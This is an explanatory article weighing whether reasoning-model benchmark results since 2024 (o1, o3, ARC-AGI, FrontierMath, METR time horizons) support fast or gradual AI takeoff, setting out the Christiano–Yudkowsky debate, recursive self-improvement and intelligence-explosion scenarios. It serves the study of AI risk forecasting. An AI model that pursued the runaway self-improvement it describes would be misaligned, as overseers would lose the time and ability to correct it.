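# Reasoning models and benchmark jumps since 2024 as evidence about AI takeoff

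## What the two views of takeoff predict, and what counts as a jump

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about how that period would unfold. Some expect gradual progress, in which each generation of systems is somewhat better than the last and the world has years to notice. Others expect modest systems to give way within months, or even hours, to one far more capable than any before it. Since late 2024, both sides have had new evidence to argue over from the benchmark scores of OpenAI's models o1 and o3, and from a trend that the evaluator METR found in the length of tasks AI can complete. These results might show sudden jumps, a smooth trend or a trend that sped up, and it is not obvious which view each of those would support.

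*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's summary of the dispute on Astral Codex Ten, explains why the speed of takeoff matters for how people prepare. In a slow takeoff, people can test AI that is slightly below human level, see how it behaves and involve governments before the situation becomes desperate, so the useful work is largely in institutions and policy. A fast takeoff gives little warning, so researchers would need a theory of how to control such a system beforehand, without trial and error. Whoever built the system first would make most of the decisions.

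Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The models at issue are mostly reasoning models. Developers train these language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to write a long chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning text, before answering. Chain of thought was already popular by 2022, but explicit training to reason began with o1, as *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) notes. Inference-time scaling means improving answers by using more computation when the model is run, through longer reasoning or more attempts.

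### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that a slightly worse version of almost any valuable technology is easier to build and nearly as useful, so if many people are trying, someone will build the worse version first. AI that can transform the world economy over several years should therefore come before AI that can do it in one. The argument depends on heavy investment, because large, easy improvements are common in a field with a handful of workers and become scarce once thousands of well-funded people are looking for them.

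Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output now doubles roughly every 25 years, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would mean faster growth than anyone alive has seen. Other writers use the word differently. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, a slow takeoff in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* lasts decades or centuries. AI Impacts also checked whether economic output had ever doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long, and found two apparent cases in one dataset, around the agricultural revolution. Christiano conceded the point, though he suspects that better data would make these cases less pronounced.

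When he wrote the essay, he gave fast takeoff, by this test, about a 30% chance. In a later comment on the post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, he raised that to 40–50%, with nearly all of it on scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast. He gave less than a 10% chance to scenarios in which powerful AI arrives out of nowhere.

The arithmetic in that comment shows why the boundary is so near. Suppose AI replaces human labour perfectly, so total output is human output, say 100, plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from about 1 to 100 and total output from about 101 to 200. A little ordinary growth would complete a four-year doubling before the one-year doubling begins, so takeoff counts as slow. If AI output instead quadruples every year,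 the one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 50 to 200. Total output rose only from about 100 to 150 over the previous four years, so takeoff counts as fast, although neither AI output nor total output jumps. Christiano thought AI's economic output was then more than tripling each year. He expected that growth to slow for several reasons, including the need for humans and AI to work together and the time it takes to build computers.

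### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and the best-known defender of abrupt takeoff, went through the essay point by point in September 2021 and then argued with Christiano over online chat. He did not deny that precursors would exist. He said that people looking back can always find a quantity that rose smoothly, but it may not be one that anyone was watching at the time or that determined what happened to them.

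Astral Codex Ten illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, the result is a paper in a minor journal about progress on some benchmark, but the same tripling from 66 to 200 changes society completely.

Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that ability may not grow in proportion to technology, nor impact in proportion to ability, so a precursor with 95% of the technology may have far less than 10% of the impact. Chimpanzees, for example, share most of the human brain's design but have built no spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or engineering, so easy improvements in those abilities remained available, whereas AI companies constantly select for usefulness and will find such gains early. This is a good answer to the chimpanzee analogy, but it does not settle whether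 AI has some core of general ability that arrives late and all at once. Yudkowsky sees a hint of this in the human case.

They also disagreed about AI that improves AI. Christiano held that AI systems would be mediocre at self-improvement before they were great at it. Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny change in the input can completely change the outcome. The reaction dies out if each neutron releases 0.999 more on average, but grows without limit if each releases 1.001. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* objects that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate the world, so anyone who expects this one to do so needs a specific reason.

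Yudkowsky also did not accept world output as the measure. He thought regulation and slow adoption could keep moderately powerful AI from showing up in economic statistics, and he expected output to stay near its usual path until the end. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly distinguishes a takeoff in capability from one in the economy. If laboratories made rapid progress but their advances spread slowly, outsiders would see little of it. Christiano's test could therefore indicate a "fast" takeoff merely because companies were slow to adopt what the laboratories had.

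### How to size a jump

Calling a result a jump requires a trend to compare it with. AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes a measure well above what past progress predicted, and sizes it by the years of past progress it equals:

$$\text{size in years} = \frac{\text{observed value} - \text{value the trend predicted}}{\text{past progress per year}}$$

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. A measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, so the trend predicts 610 today. A new device reaches 800. That is 190 above the trend, or 95 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the jump counts as a 95-year discontinuity. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the same calculation works on its logarithm.

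In 2007, for example, the best chess programs' ratings rose above trend by the equivalent of a little over five years of progress. This was about as large as jumps in computer chess got. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, found no jump of more than ten years in those ratings between 1984 and 2018.

AI Impacts at first judged jumps of more than ten years to be rare, with about five verified cases across all of technology. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) later examined 38 trends and found that 53% had at least one jump of more than ten years and 32% had a clear one of more than a hundred. She concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". Her team had chosen trends in which it suspected jumps, so these shares are closer to a ceiling than to a base rate. They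 also count jumps anywhere in a trend's long history, and only 1.4% of new data points were clear hundred-year jumps. A large jump is therefore less likely than not for any particular advance in AI, but it would not be extraordinary.

Whether an advance counts as a jump can depend heavily on the measure. In energy released per unit of weight, nuclear weapons were a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but AI Impacts could not show that they were clearly an advance in explosive power per dollar. In Grace's data, trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. A single AI benchmark may be more like a product feature such as ship size than a broad measure such as the overall value of shipping.

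### Level shifts, slope changes and thresholds

Quite different underlying patterns can produce a surprising result. In the invented figures below, a system's score has been rising by 10 points a year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, old trend | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Score, level shift | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
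| Score, slope change | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Threshold effect: dollars a day earned by the old-trend system | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 50 | 51 |

A level shift is a one-time rise above the trend, after which progress continues at the old rate. In the table, the level shift in year 5 puts the score 30 points above the 50 that the trend predicted, which is equal to three years of progress. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate, with or without a level shift. In the table, the rate doubles in year 5, and at first the score is only one year ahead of the trend. Both series reach 100 in year 7, but in year 8 the series with the level shift is at 110 and the one with the slope change is at 120. The gap keeps widening after that, so confusing the two leads to badly wrong forecasts.

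One new data point is not enough to distinguish a jump from a faster trend. AI Impacts starts a new, faster trend only after two surprising points in a row. The two patterns also often occur together. When physicists found the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 in 1987, the record temperature for superconduction jumped by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the yearly gain rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin. Of the 15 trends in which Grace saw a sharp change of rate, 14 had a discontinuity at the same time. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is some reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

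The bottom row shows a threshold effect, in which a smooth input crosses a point where usefulness changes suddenly. The score stays on its old trend, but between years 5 and 6 it passes the level a customer needs, and earnings rise to 50 dollars instead of the 6 expected from their own trend. This counts as a jump of 44 years in earnings, with no jump in the score.

Transatlantic flight is an example of this. Aeroplanes gained speed and range gradually from 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly some 1,600 miles without stopping. In 1919, when one did, it crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Anyone following the range of aeroplanes could have predicted the jump.

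A benchmark's scoring can produce a jump even when a model improves gradually. If a problem has ten steps and earns credit only when all ten are right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 11% of such problems. At 95% per step, it solves about 60%.

AI Impacts doubts that thresholds often cause jumps in value, as opposed to jumps in technical performance. If everyone knows that a certain level of performance will pay a hundred times more, developers will spend heavily to reach it early, and the cost will offset much of the gain. This is the same as Christiano's investment argument, and it fails when people don't know where the threshold is.

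### Continuous progress can still be fast

"Gradual" can mean that progress has no jumps or that it takes a long time, and the first can be true without the second. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares takeoff to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but very steep. Tom Davidson, the researcher whose model the post discusses, expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expected clearly superhuman systems within another year.

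A more recent takeoff model has no jumps and is faster still. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), capability runs from 0, where AI can automate coding, to 1, where it surpasses top human experts. The pace depends on the computing power used for research and on how much the AI itself helps. The same computing power yields progress ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months, about 15 for the first half of the scale and 3 for the second. A government that relied on the first year's pace would badly overestimate its remaining time, even though progress is continuous throughout.

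Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* likewise argues that progress could be very rapid even without jumps in capability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats progress as roughly continuous relative to computation, research effort and data, but warns that if AI speeds up research, there may be very little calendar time to react.

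It is uncertain whether such a feedback loop would sustain itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled AI research with computing power and human labour held fixed, and the acceleration sustained itself in 49% of simulation runs. The pace of efficiency gains was right at the threshold the loop requires. This resembles Yudkowsky's chain reaction because a small difference in one rate decides which of two very different futures follows, even though every curve is continuous.

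### What would count as evidence

A result favours one view only if it was more likely under that view than under the other. Suppose someone starts at even odds and thinks a smooth benchmark trend had a 90% chance if Christiano is right and a 60% chance if Yudkowsky is. Seeing the smooth trend moves the odds to three to two in Christiano's favour, which is some evidence for his view but far from conclusive.

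The 2021 exchange shows how hard the rule is to apply. Christiano's rough prediction was that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, would start below 10 million dollars a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two, because his confident claims were about what happens after AI crosses some critical point. Christiano complained, fairly, that someone with a view this loose about the near future should not claim credit when something startling happens. Smooth progress is also only weak evidence against such a view.

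Christiano's view allows for jumps in areas where few people had been working. He attributed the leap in computer Go to the move from individual programmers to a large laboratory. A leap on a new or neglected benchmark is therefore weak evidence against his view, but a jump equal to ten years of earlier progress on a broad measure, in a field already spending billions, would be strong evidence against it.

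A trend that speeds up is even harder to attribute to one view, because Christiano expects one too. In the debate, he described AI doubling the speed of AI research, doubling it again after perhaps six months, and then again after three. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how long AI will stay moderately good at this work. Christiano thought that once AI's output matched that of humans, AI would take about a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as impactful. Yudkowsky thought AI would go from mediocre to great at self-improvement in a month, or possibly an hour.

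## What o1 and o3 scored, and what the extra computation bought

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024, and announced o3 three months later. Both scored far above earlier models on a few hard tests. Part of the improvement came from better training and part from using far more computation on each question.

### How OpenAI trained o1

Before o1, developers improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more text. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a further stage, in which the model writes chains of thought for many problems and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of reasoning that earn a reward more likely. o1 learned in this stage to catch its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the first one failed. OpenAI did not publish how it set the rewards. ARC Prize,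 a foundation that runs reasoning benchmarks, guessed in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that the rewards came from automatic checking in mathematics and code, and from human labels for less exact skills such as planning.

When people ask o1 a question, they see only a summary of its chain of thought, followed by the answer.

OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. One plots accuracy against the computation spent on training, the other against the computation spent on answering. Both use a logarithmic scale for computation, and in both the points rise smoothly. The relationship is roughly

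$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} C$$

where *C* is computation and *b* is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase. If *b* were 10, ten times the computation would raise a score from 50% to 60%, but reaching 70% would take a hundred times.

The curves cover only o1. Neither chart includes GPT-4o, the earlier model that OpenAI used for comparison, so the size of the step between the two models has to come from their scores on the 2024 exam:

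| Model | One answer per question | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

These figures come from OpenAI's appendix. The main text gives GPT-4o 12% for a single answer, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score by only 4 points, far too little to close the gap with o1. Most of the gap came from the new training and the longer reasoning that went with it. o1 reached 93% when OpenAI generated 1,000 answers to each question and picked among them with a learned scoring function.

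The improvement was uneven. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, o1 scored 90.8% to GPT-4o's 88.0%, though there was little room left to gain. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview's answers in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some language tasks.

### o3 on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed to test whether a system can handle new kinds of problems. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the format in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The rule might be to colour in every closed shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two guesses. An early estimate put average human accuracy at about 85%.

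Language models did badly at this for years. On the first version, ARC-AGI-1, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. o1-preview scored 18%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, scored 14% in about a tenth of the time. The training that had greatly raised the AIME score helped little here. ARC Prize suggested that o1 had learned to reuse familiar patterns of reasoning but still struggled to put together new ones.

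o3 then scored 75.7%, as Chollet reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The model attempted each puzzle 6 times for that result. With 1,024 attempts, and about 172 times the computation, it scored 87.5%. Mitchell understands the procedure as a vote, in which the answer that appears most often wins.

ARC Prize now estimates that o3 cost about $26 per puzzle in the smaller run and $4,560 in the larger one. It has revised these estimates twice, using the prices of other OpenAI models. The original figure for the smaller run was about $20, and Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted a bill of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. All of these figures are higher than the roughly $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize paid people.

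### What 172 times the computation bought

The larger run gained 11.8 points. A factor of 172 is about 2.2 tenfold increases, so the return was

$$\frac{87.5 - 75.7}{\log_{10} 172} \approx 5.3 \text{ points per tenfold increase}$$

The rate of gain was similar on the AIME, where using 64 answers instead of one raised o1's score by 8.9 points, or about 4.9 points per tenfold increase in answers. Points understate gains near the top of a scale, and o3's failure rate did fall by about half, from 24.3% to 12.5%, but this cost about $4,500 more per puzzle.

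Voting has diminishing returns because it removes only random errors. Suppose the right answer to a puzzle comes up in 40% of attempts and no wrong answer comes up in more than 20%. With six attempts, a wrong answer may still win by chance, but with a thousand it almost never will. If a wrong answer comes up more often than the right one, extra attempts make the vote more likely to fail.

Longer reasoning also has limits. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to reason and added the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, to make it continue. This often led the model to recheck its work, and raised its AIME score from 50% to 57%. The gains had flattened by the sixth extension, and forcing the model to continue too often could send it into repetitive loops.

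Extra attempts help much more when something can check them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had GPT-4o write 2,048 short programs for each ARC puzzle and tested them against the puzzle's examples. This method scored 43%, compared with 5% when GPT-4o answered directly. Accuracy again rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of programs. ARC Prize calculated that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle, so o3 must have been doing something more efficient.

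### How large the ARC-AGI jump was

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of past progress it equals, and here that number depends almost entirely on which past results make up the trend. The table treats the last score in each row as the score expected from the trend for December 2024.

| Earlier results used as the trend | Progress per year | How far ahead 75.7% is |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (0%, 2020) to GPT-4o (5%, 2024) | 1.25 points | about 57 years |
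| GPT-3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (14%, 2024) | 3.5 points | about 18 years |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4o with Greenblatt's program search (43%, 2024) | 10.75 points | about 3 years |
| Best contest entry, 33% to 55.5% in about six months of 2024 | 45 points | about 5 months |

XAGI Labs' *o3 solves AIME, GPQA, Codeforces, makes 11 years of progress in ARC-AGI* reposts a commentator's summary that equates even the 87.5% score with only about 11 years of progress. The commentator used a curve from GPT-3 to GPT-4o but gave no formula. A steepening curve predicts faster progress than a straight line, so the same score is fewer years ahead of the curve's prediction.

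The contest in the last row ran on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. ARC Prize also reported that a large ensemble of low-compute Kaggle entries could score 81%. That is above o3's low-compute result and 6.5 points below its high-compute result, so by this comparison there was hardly a jump.

The Kaggle comparison is flawed too, because the contest entries and o3 were tested on different puzzles. The entries ran on a fully private set of 100, while o3, which needs an internet connection, ran on a separate semi-private set. The contestants also built their systems only for this kind of puzzle. Other general models are a better comparison for judging general ability, and o3 scored much higher than they did.

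But the o3 that took this test was also partly specialized for it, because OpenAI had trained it on 300 of the 400 public training puzzles. At the time, ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, with less computation available and no direct training on ARC. It scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). Both scores are far above GPT-4o's, but the higher one is slightly below that of the best Kaggle entry of 2024.

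The timing also fits Christiano's view that large, easy improvements remain in neglected areas. Before the prize launched in June 2024, the best contest systems had reached only about 35%. The prize then drew 1,430 teams, and ARC Prize (2024) reports that at least seven well-funded startups shifted their priorities to the benchmark. Scores were already rising quickly when o3 arrived.

### FrontierMath

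FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI that typically take a specialist several hours each. In December 2024, the best models solved about 2% of them. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Epoch AI had announced the benchmark only the month before, so there was no trend to measure a jump against.

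When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. Crouse (2025) points out in *OpenAI's o3* that both the model and the set of problems had changed since December. The December version had also used more computation. Even the lower score was about five times the previous best.

OpenAI's role in FrontierMath made its own figure harder to trust. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems, and has the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI was setting aside for independent tests. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know this. OpenAI had only verbally agreed not to train on the material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. There is no evidence that it broke the agreement.

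The scores were also easy to misread. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that the smaller o3-mini did about as well as o3 on FrontierMath when it could run Python code. But to the writer's knowledge, o3-mini could not solve any recent problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students.

In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version that fixed errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*), so o3's 25% and 10% are not directly comparable with scores on the current version. By then, AI was also moving on to problems with no known answer. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, Levent Alpöge has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with Anthropic's Claude.

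### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize launched a harder set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Chollet had guessed that o3 might score under 30% on it, even with a lot of computation. The released o3 scored under 3%, so its gains on the first set barely carried over to harder puzzles of the same kind. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best contest entry of 2025 reached 24%. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25%.

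ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no stated rules or goal. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) reports that the best verified score rose from 0.51% at launch to 7.78% in July. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. By December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the standard test setup, 81.2%.

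ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on the software used to run the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for an earlier model.

Language models took more than four years to get from 0% to 18% on ARC-AGI-1, and less than six months to go from under 1% to over 60% on ARC-AGI-3. Scores rise this steeply partly because ARC Prize designs each new benchmark to be hard for current models, so scores start near zero and have plenty of room to rise.

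### Step change or continuous progress?

Chollet called the o3 result a "step-function increase in AI capabilities". In his account, older language models store millions of small programs and fetch whichever fits the prompt, so they fail when a task needs a new one. He thought that o3 builds a new program for each puzzle by searching through possible chains of thought, presumably with another model judging them. He argued that making the older models larger would never have produced these scores.

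The record from GPT-3 to GPT-4o supports him on that last point, but his account of the mechanism was speculation, and OpenAI's is simpler. *o3 oh my* (2024) quotes OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese describing o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and o3 as the result of scaling up that training. If so, o3 was further along a training curve that OpenAI had published in September, rather than a new kind of system. Greenblatt had also got more than halfway to o3's score with GPT-4o, although he needed a program to check the answers.

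Greenblatt thinks reasoning models were arguably the largest publicly known AI breakthrough in a year and a half, but that they still arrived very continuously. Before them, ordinary models could already reason step by step with chain-of-thought prompting. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI had a prototype of the new method by November 2023, ten months before o1-preview. Each model that followed was better than the last.

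This is good evidence that progress was continuous inside OpenAI. But outsiders could not test the prototype, so they saw OpenAI's AIME score go from around 10% to 74% in a single announcement. For them, the prototype was the kind of unwatched precursor Yudkowsky had described.

Competitors caught up quickly. *The new 'line go up' in AI* (2024) notes that Google released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, in December 2024. Muennighoff and colleagues measured its AIME score at 60%. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 within about five months of o1-preview, and it scored 79.8% to o1's 74.4%. Muennighoff's team raised an ordinary open model from 27% to 50% with only 1,000 worked examples and 26 minutes of training on 16 chips. The examples came from Google's reasoning model, so the team was copying its reasoning skill, but the ordinary model must already have been close to having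 that skill.

Replication may have been fast because several laboratories were already near the method, or because it was easy to copy once OpenAI had shown that it worked. The first explanation is probably at least partly true, because DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages on millions of samples, which would have been a lot to organise from nothing in a few months. Either way, OpenAI did not stay far ahead for long.

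Greenblatt does not think the episode rules out something more abrupt. He gives about a 10% chance that a big algorithmic breakthrough takes AI from well below "very powerful" to that level in roughly a month. He also gives about a 40% chance, with a lot of uncertainty, that very powerful AI emerges while a method invented within the previous year is substantially speeding up progress.

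## METR's time horizon: how the trend is measured and how fast it runs

Scores on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath are hard to place on a long trend, but the evaluator METR has a measure that covers both GPT-2, from 2019, and the models of 2026. METR rates each task by how long a human expert takes to do it, and each model by the length of task it can complete.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that METR predicts an AI agent will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The agent is a language model plus software that lets it run commands and write code. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell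 script, which takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a financial testing tool to run about 30 times faster takes eight hours.

METR first paid professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks, with bonuses for speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if two people finished in one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours. METR's researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

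An agent then attempts each task about eight times (six in METR's current procedure), and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. On tasks with a continuous score, any score below human level counts as a failure.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. METR (2026) gives the horizon at any other success rate *p* as

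$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which makes *β* about 1. The predicted success rate is then *h*/(*h* + *t*), which is 33% on a two-hour task and 11% on an eight-hour one.

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, though people often take it to mean that the AI can work alone for two hours. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than a person. The chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

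The time horizon also varies across kinds of work. A researcher who helped create the measure, writing for METR (2026), reports that horizons are similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee was about two minutes.

### Doubling times since 2019

In METR's data, as listed in *AI Doubling Rate*, GPT-2's horizon was 2.4 seconds in February 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 59 minutes six years later. That is about 10.5 doublings, or one every 6.8 months. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line through the logarithms of all the horizons and got a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months.

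METR also noticed that recent models were improving faster. The doubling time for models from 2024 alone was about three months, but there were too few data points to rule out noise.

In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks for Time Horizon 1.1 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It did not retest models from before 2023, so the second row of the table uses their old estimates.

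| Estimate | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First suite, 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days (7.0 months) | 171–249 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2019 | 196 days (6.5 months) | |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 107–161 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | |

Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. On the first suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new suite is better, but that its tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

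By May 2026, the new suite was also too easy to measure the best models reliably. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart that month and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Few tasks are that long, and METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. When an agent solves most of the tasks, the point where its curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of tasks with estimated lengths.

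METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old seven-month rate. The interval corresponds to yearly growth of about fivefold to fiftyfold. It excludes seven months, so progress is faster than the long-run average. But it includes January's estimate of 4.3 months, so it isn't clear that progress has sped up again since then.

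### How far o3 was ahead of the trend

METR's horizons allow a fairer estimate of o3's jump than ARC-AGI does, because the trend behind them is longer. If the horizon doubles every seven months, then

$$\text{lead in months} = 7 \times \log_2\left(\frac{h_{\text{new}}}{h_{\text{old}}}\right) - \text{months elapsed}$$

On the first suite, GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes and o3 had one of 94. The result depends on which earlier model is the starting point:

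| Starting point | Horizon | o3, April 2025 | Progress at the seven-month rate | Time elapsed | o3's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 9.2 minutes | 94 minutes | 23 months | 11 months | 12 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 94 minutes | 29 months | 25 months | 4 months |

GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4 but was only about five months' worth of progress beyond it, so most of o3's lead measured from GPT-4o came from making up that shortfall. On Time Horizon 1.1, o3's leads are larger, at 21 months measured from GPT-4o and 11 months measured from GPT-4.

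Kwa and colleagues also found o1 above the long-run trend line, though again they could not easily distinguish the gap from noise. The error on a single model's horizon has usually been about a factor of two in each direction, equivalent to seven months of progress. Errors in comparisons between models are somewhat smaller, because a suite that is too easy inflates all their horizons.

So o3 was probably ahead of the trend, by between a few months and two years. That lead is well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a large discontinuity. It is also well short of the 18- or 57-year lead estimated for o3's ARC-AGI score from comparisons with earlier general models.

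The reasoning models failed in different ways from earlier models. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by o1. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did this in only 2. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too early.

### Two forecasts

Forecasts made in advance test a trend better than curves fitted afterwards. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours. He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. He saw no very large jumps, even though developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning.

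Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) describes an error in the other direction. On 14 January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated that the long-run trend would bring it to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might have sped up, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40.

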